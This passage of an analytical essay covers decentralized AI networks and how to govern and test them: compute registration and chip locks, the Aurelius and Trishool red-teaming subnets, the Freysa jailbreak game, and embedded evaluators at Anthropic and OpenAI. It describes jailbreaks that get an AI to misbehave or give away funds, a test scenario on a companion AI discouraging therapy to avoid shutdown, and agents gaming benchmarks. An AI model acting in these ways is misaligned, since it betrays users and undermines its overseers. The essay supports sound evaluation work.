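| Requiring registration of clusters with a lot of memory | Medium | Would cover miners with large machines |
| Inspecting sites at short notice | Medium | Small, unless inspectors reach many miners at once |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Better, because investigators can join and see where updates go |

Rahman also rated limits on internet speed as highly effective against private developers, but rejected them because they would burden everyone else.

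The memory rule covers clusters of chips that a limit based on speed alone would miss. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips, for example, have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman estimates that counting memory as well as speed would raise the cost of secretly developing a 10²⁵-operation model by about 50%.

Registration could affect large-scale miners. Covenant AI expected each miner to have at least eight B200 chips, which are about as powerful as 18 H100s, so a typical miner would have had to register under the proposed treaty. Networks that use ordinary consumer chips would be harder to cover.

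Governments could also act on the services that miners share. Templar's miners exchange updates through online storage, so the storage provider could interrupt a run by blocking access. The miners could move to another provider, but they would first have to agree on one. Many miners may also rent their chips from cloud companies, which already keep billing records and know how much computing each customer uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognize AI training from such data with 95% accuracy when customers aren't trying to disguise it, but that the accuracy falls when a run is spread across several providers.

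The most direct control would be a lock in the chip. Under one proposal, chips would need a licence that a government agency renewed periodically, much like the weekly approval Buterin suggested. If enough chips had such locks, governments could halt a network without persuading any miner to leave. They would first have to agree on who could refuse a licence, and whoever held that power could also switch off harmless models.

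Rahman notes that these locks don't exist on current chips, and that adding them later would require firmware many chips lack. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a related device, a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations. The meter would then take another four years to become widespread. Even if the companies had started in 2026, such meters would not be common until the early 2030s, and miners could keep using their older chips even then.

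## Adversarial testing paid for in tokens

A network that is hard to stop makes it more important to find a model's faults early. Bittensor has already attracted many people who are good at finding loopholes, and some of its subnets pay them to look for harmful behavior in AI models. This is adversarial testing, which means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. Such testing is useful if it meets five conditions:

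1. The target matters, because people rely on it or on systems like it.
2. The testers are independent of whoever made the target.
3. Other people can reproduce the findings.
4. The testers tell someone who can fix the fault.
5. There is evidence that a fix followed.

Suppose a tester gets a pharmacy's chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose and sends the conversation to the pharmacy. The pharmacy reproduces the failure, corrects the chatbot, and checks that the same questions now get a safe answer. This process meets all five conditions. The thief who emptied Bittensor wallets in July 2024 also exposed a real weakness, but told nobody and kept the money. An attack like that can lead to a fix, but only after the victims have lost money and discovered the attack.

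### Aurelius

Aurelius pays miners for prompts that make a language model misbehave. As Aurelius describes the procedure, a miner runs a prompt on the target model and rates the answer with automated tools, such as classifiers that detect toxic language. The miner then submits the prompt, the answer, the ratings and a hash of the record. Validators rerun the prompt on the same model with the same settings, check the miner's ratings, and decide whether the failure is meaningful enough to go into a dataset.

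A body called the Tribunate writes the scoring rubric, approves the tools, adjusts the rewards and curates the data. Its members may receive a share of emissions and "long-term authority over how alignment is measured", according to Aurelius. The founder, McCaffrey, has explained that validators reward whatever the protocol designates as valuable. Aurelius therefore spreads the search for failures among many people but leaves a small group to decide what counts as a failure. Members who share in the emissions have a reason to prefer a rubric that produces a steady supply of failures.

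Aurelius does best on independence and reproducibility. Its miners don't work for the model's developer, and at launch the target was an open-source model that anyone could rerun. The hash can prove that nobody altered a record, but it helps less with reproducibility than the documentation suggests, because getting the same answer again also requires the same random choices and chips that round numbers the same way.

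There is much less evidence about disclosure and fixes. Aurelius intends each record to include the prompt, the model's unaltered response, the validators' scores and labels such as "bias" or "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). McCaffrey told TAO Daily at launch that the results could already go into open datasets for researchers and developers. But he named no developer that had used them, and he expected the first revenue to take up to a year. Attackers can also read a published dataset as soon as developers can, and developers are not required to read it.

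Aurelius has since worked on methods that might help repair models. Macrocosmos' *Aurelius Steering Competition* describes a joint contest to find directions inside a language model, which are patterns that steer its answers toward a chosen concept when added to its activations. A developer might use one to make a model more honest, for example, but would still need tests to find out what to change.

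### Trishool

Work on Trishool, Bittensor's subnet 23, can reach developers more directly because the subnet builds on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing models. In Petri, an "auditor" model acts out a scenario with the target model, and a "judge" model scores the conversation for misaligned behavior. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. A good new scenario from Trishool could therefore improve the testing of models that many people use.

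Petri originally came with 111 scenarios. Astroware, the company behind Trishool, ran 32 challenges over ten weeks to collect more. Astroware's *6,000 Hours of Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that 392 people took part, including specialists in medicine, law and finance, and that 200 scenarios passed review.

In one scenario, a companion AI is helping a grieving widow who is considering therapy, and the service will permanently shut the AI down if she agrees to it. In a matching version, the service continues whatever she decides. If a model discourages therapy only in the first version, the threat of shutdown is the likely cause. A pair like this is more informative than a single test because it helps distinguish generally bad advice from a reaction to one kind of pressure.

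The effort averaged 30 hours per surviving scenario. Astroware also reports cutting roughly 40% of the candidates, which would mean it started with about 330. But TAO Daily's *How Trishool Scales Anthropic’s Petri Framework through Bittensor* reports thousands of raw scenarios, so the 40% presumably refers to a late stage of review.

Astroware calls the 200 scenarios the largest outside contribution to Anthropic's tools for evaluating alignment, but in March 2026 Anthropic still had not accepted the proposal to add them to Petri. TAO Daily's *Trishool (SN23) Just Got Accepted Into Anthropic’s Claude Partner Network* describes a closer business relationship, but joining a commercial program doesn't show that Anthropic used the scenarios. The scenarios are also only tests, so someone has to run them on a model to learn whether it fails, then tell its developer.

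The best evidence of a fix concerns Astroware's own product, a guard model that screens users' requests before they reach a chatbot. Astroware started with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, trained it on its own safety data, and hardened it against jailbreaks that Trishool's miners had found. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* reports that the model's average F1 score rose from 0.8576 to 0.8654. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged requests that are really harmful, with recall (*R*), the share of harmful requests that the guard flags:

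F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If precision and recall were equal, the improvement would mean catching about 0.8 more of every 100 harmful requests. This is a small gain, and some or all of it may have come from Astroware's own data rather than the miners' discoveries.

TAO Daily's *Chutes Adopts Trishool’s Halo Guard in a Major Bittensor Product Deployment* reports that Chutes, another Bittensor subnet, put the guard into two chat products. But Astroware builds the guard models and also runs the network that tests them, so it isn't an independent judge of how well they work. Individual miners may be independent, but Astroware decides which attacks to pay for.

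TAO Daily's *Difference Between Trishool (SN23) and Aurelius (SN37)* says Trishool has a much larger ambition, to guarantee that a model stays aligned under extreme testing. Testing can't guarantee that. If 3,000 attacks drawn at random from some collection all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 attacks in that collection would succeed, but we would learn little about attacks nobody had thought to include.

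### When testers are paid by a score

Paying for failures encourages testers to produce failures that score well, whether or not they are important. A miner might find one working jailbreak and submit a hundred versions of it, seeking payment for each although they all exploit the same fault. Another might ask a model to write a villain's speech for a play, then submit the result because a classifier rates the insults as toxic, even though the speech may not show any fault in the model.

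Rerunning a prompt catches a miner who makes up the model's answer, but not one who submits a harmless speech as a failure. Someone still has to judge whether the reported failure is meaningful. Aurelius gives that job to validators and rewards those who tend to agree with each other, which brings back the problem of weight copying.

Trishool's defences against low-quality submissions include a limit of one scenario per miner per day and a language model that rejects scenarios too similar to earlier ones. A person with ten accounts could still submit ten scenarios a day. Miners can run Petri on their own computers before submitting, which helps them improve their scenarios but also lets them search for whatever the judge model scores highly.

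Trishool's most promising defence is a test with a known answer. Its instructions describe running a scenario on five models, one of which is misaligned, and scoring the scenario 1 if it leads to the right model being identified and 0 otherwise. The villain's speech would fail this test if all five models wrote it equally readily. A useless scenario would pass one time in five by luck, but requiring it to pass three separate trials would reduce that chance to 0.8%.

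The weakness is that someone has to supply the misaligned model. If its builders designed it to flatter users, miners will learn to detect flattery. They could become very good at this and still miss kinds of deception the builders hadn't imagined.

Requiring failures to be reproducible also discourages miners from reporting rare ones. Suppose a prompt makes a model give dangerous advice once in 50 runs. A validator who reruns it once will miss the failure 98% of the time, and even 20 reruns will miss it two thirds of the time. But if a million people asked the model that question, about 20,000 would get the dangerous advice. To get such findings, a network would have to pay for many reruns and accept a failure rate as a valid finding, instead of checking whether the prompt works every time.

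### Freysa

Freysa, a game released on 22 November 2024, charged people to attack an AI instead of paying them to do it. The AI controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and was instructed never to give it away. Anyone who persuaded it to do so won the pool.

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and that the price rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a limit of $4,500. The prize pool received 70% of every fee. One player won $47,316.05 after 195 players had made 482 attempts. Based on that pricing, the players paid about $53,000 in total fees, more than the prize.

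By the end, a message cost $444.36 (Willison, 2024, *0xfreysa/agent*). At that price, an attempt was worth the money only if it had at least roughly a 1% chance of winning. Fees like this discourage people from submitting hundreds of shallow variations, which is the opposite of the problem Aurelius and Trishool face. They also exclude skilled testers who can't afford to lose the money.

Freysa was a decent experiment in some ways. Anyone could play, so the testers were independent. Willison notes that the AI's instructions and source code were open to inspection, so other people could study how the attack worked. The target was only a game, but the weakness was relevant to real agents that handle money, such as AIxbt.

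The experiment is less useful as a measurement. One success in 482 attempts doesn't mean that an attack has a 0.2% chance of working, because the attempts differed greatly in skill. Players could also have practised on private copies of the program, and the official count wouldn't include those attempts.

There was no particular developer to notify, because the game was supposed to end with a successful attack. Developers of other agents could learn from it, but nothing about Freysa shows that they changed anything. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in a monitor that doesn't represent the organization's official views, classifies the payout as an incident that harmed property. That seems wrong to me, since the players paid for a chance to win the money and the winner received what the rules promised.

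### Miners who test the payment rule

Some of the most effective testing on Bittensor has been accidental. Miners who stored answers for ORO's shopping tasks exposed a flaw, which ORO then fixed by testing agents on new tasks.

This case meets most of the five conditions. The miners were independent, other people could rerun their code, and a fix followed. The target mattered to ORO, but much less to the public than a widely used model would. The case fell short mainly on disclosure, because the miners disguised their answers and ORO had to find them.

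While looking for a remedy, ORO's team studied how programming contests, poker tournaments and machine-learning competitions deal with participants who game the rules. Schilbe reports that every successful system used several independent defences that fail in different ways, a lesson that other subnets could also use. Hiding the test set wasn't enough for ORO because validators can collude with miners, which means secrets don't stay safe for long.

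Accidental testing is expensive because the tester earns money for as long as the fault remains. A bounty for reporting the fault could change that. Suppose an exploit earns a miner *e* tokens a day, and the subnet has a chance *q* of discovering it each day. The miner can expect to collect about *e*/*q* tokens by keeping quiet, so reporting pays better when the bounty is larger than

*e*/*q*

If an exploit earns 10 tokens a day and has a 5% daily chance of discovery, its expected earnings are about 200 tokens, so a bounty would have to exceed that to make reporting it more profitable. Better detection reduces both the necessary bounty and the losses. The bounty would have to be restricted to unintentional faults, or subnet owners could plant loopholes and pay bounties to friends who report them.

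Repairing a payment rule improves incentive alignment and may lead to better products, but it doesn't by itself make a model safer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have traditionally lacked access to a company's most important models before release. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided six METR employees with equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own equity in the company they assess.

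*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can redact confidential information but can't veto METR's conclusions. METR's first assessment under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't fully check its reasoning.

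OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. They will examine training and internal use, which no miner on Bittensor can do, as well as test results.

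OpenAI promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the arrangements fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can request more interviews and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

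Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

| | Aurelius | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
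|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test? | Anyone who meets the network's standards | Six METR employees | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves |
| What can they examine? | An open-source model, at launch | Internal tools and confidential evidence | A few models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
| Who limits publication? | The Tribunate curates the dataset | Anthropic can redact confidential information | OpenAI can redact it too, and results on internal-only models stay private |

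The embedded evaluators do better on the first and fourth conditions because they can examine some of the most capable models and work with people who can fix a fault immediately. Token-funded testers don't need a company's permission to publish, and outsiders can repeat their tests more easily. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. METR's redacted evidence shows why access alone doesn't satisfy the third condition.

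The two approaches could also support each other. Transluce may use some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, and such an evaluator could also run Trishool's published scenarios on systems that miners can't reach. But the developer could train on those scenarios, and its model might then pass without being safer, much as ORO's agents did well on tasks they had memorized. To prevent this, a network would have to keep some scenarios secret, even from the developer, until an evaluator had used them.
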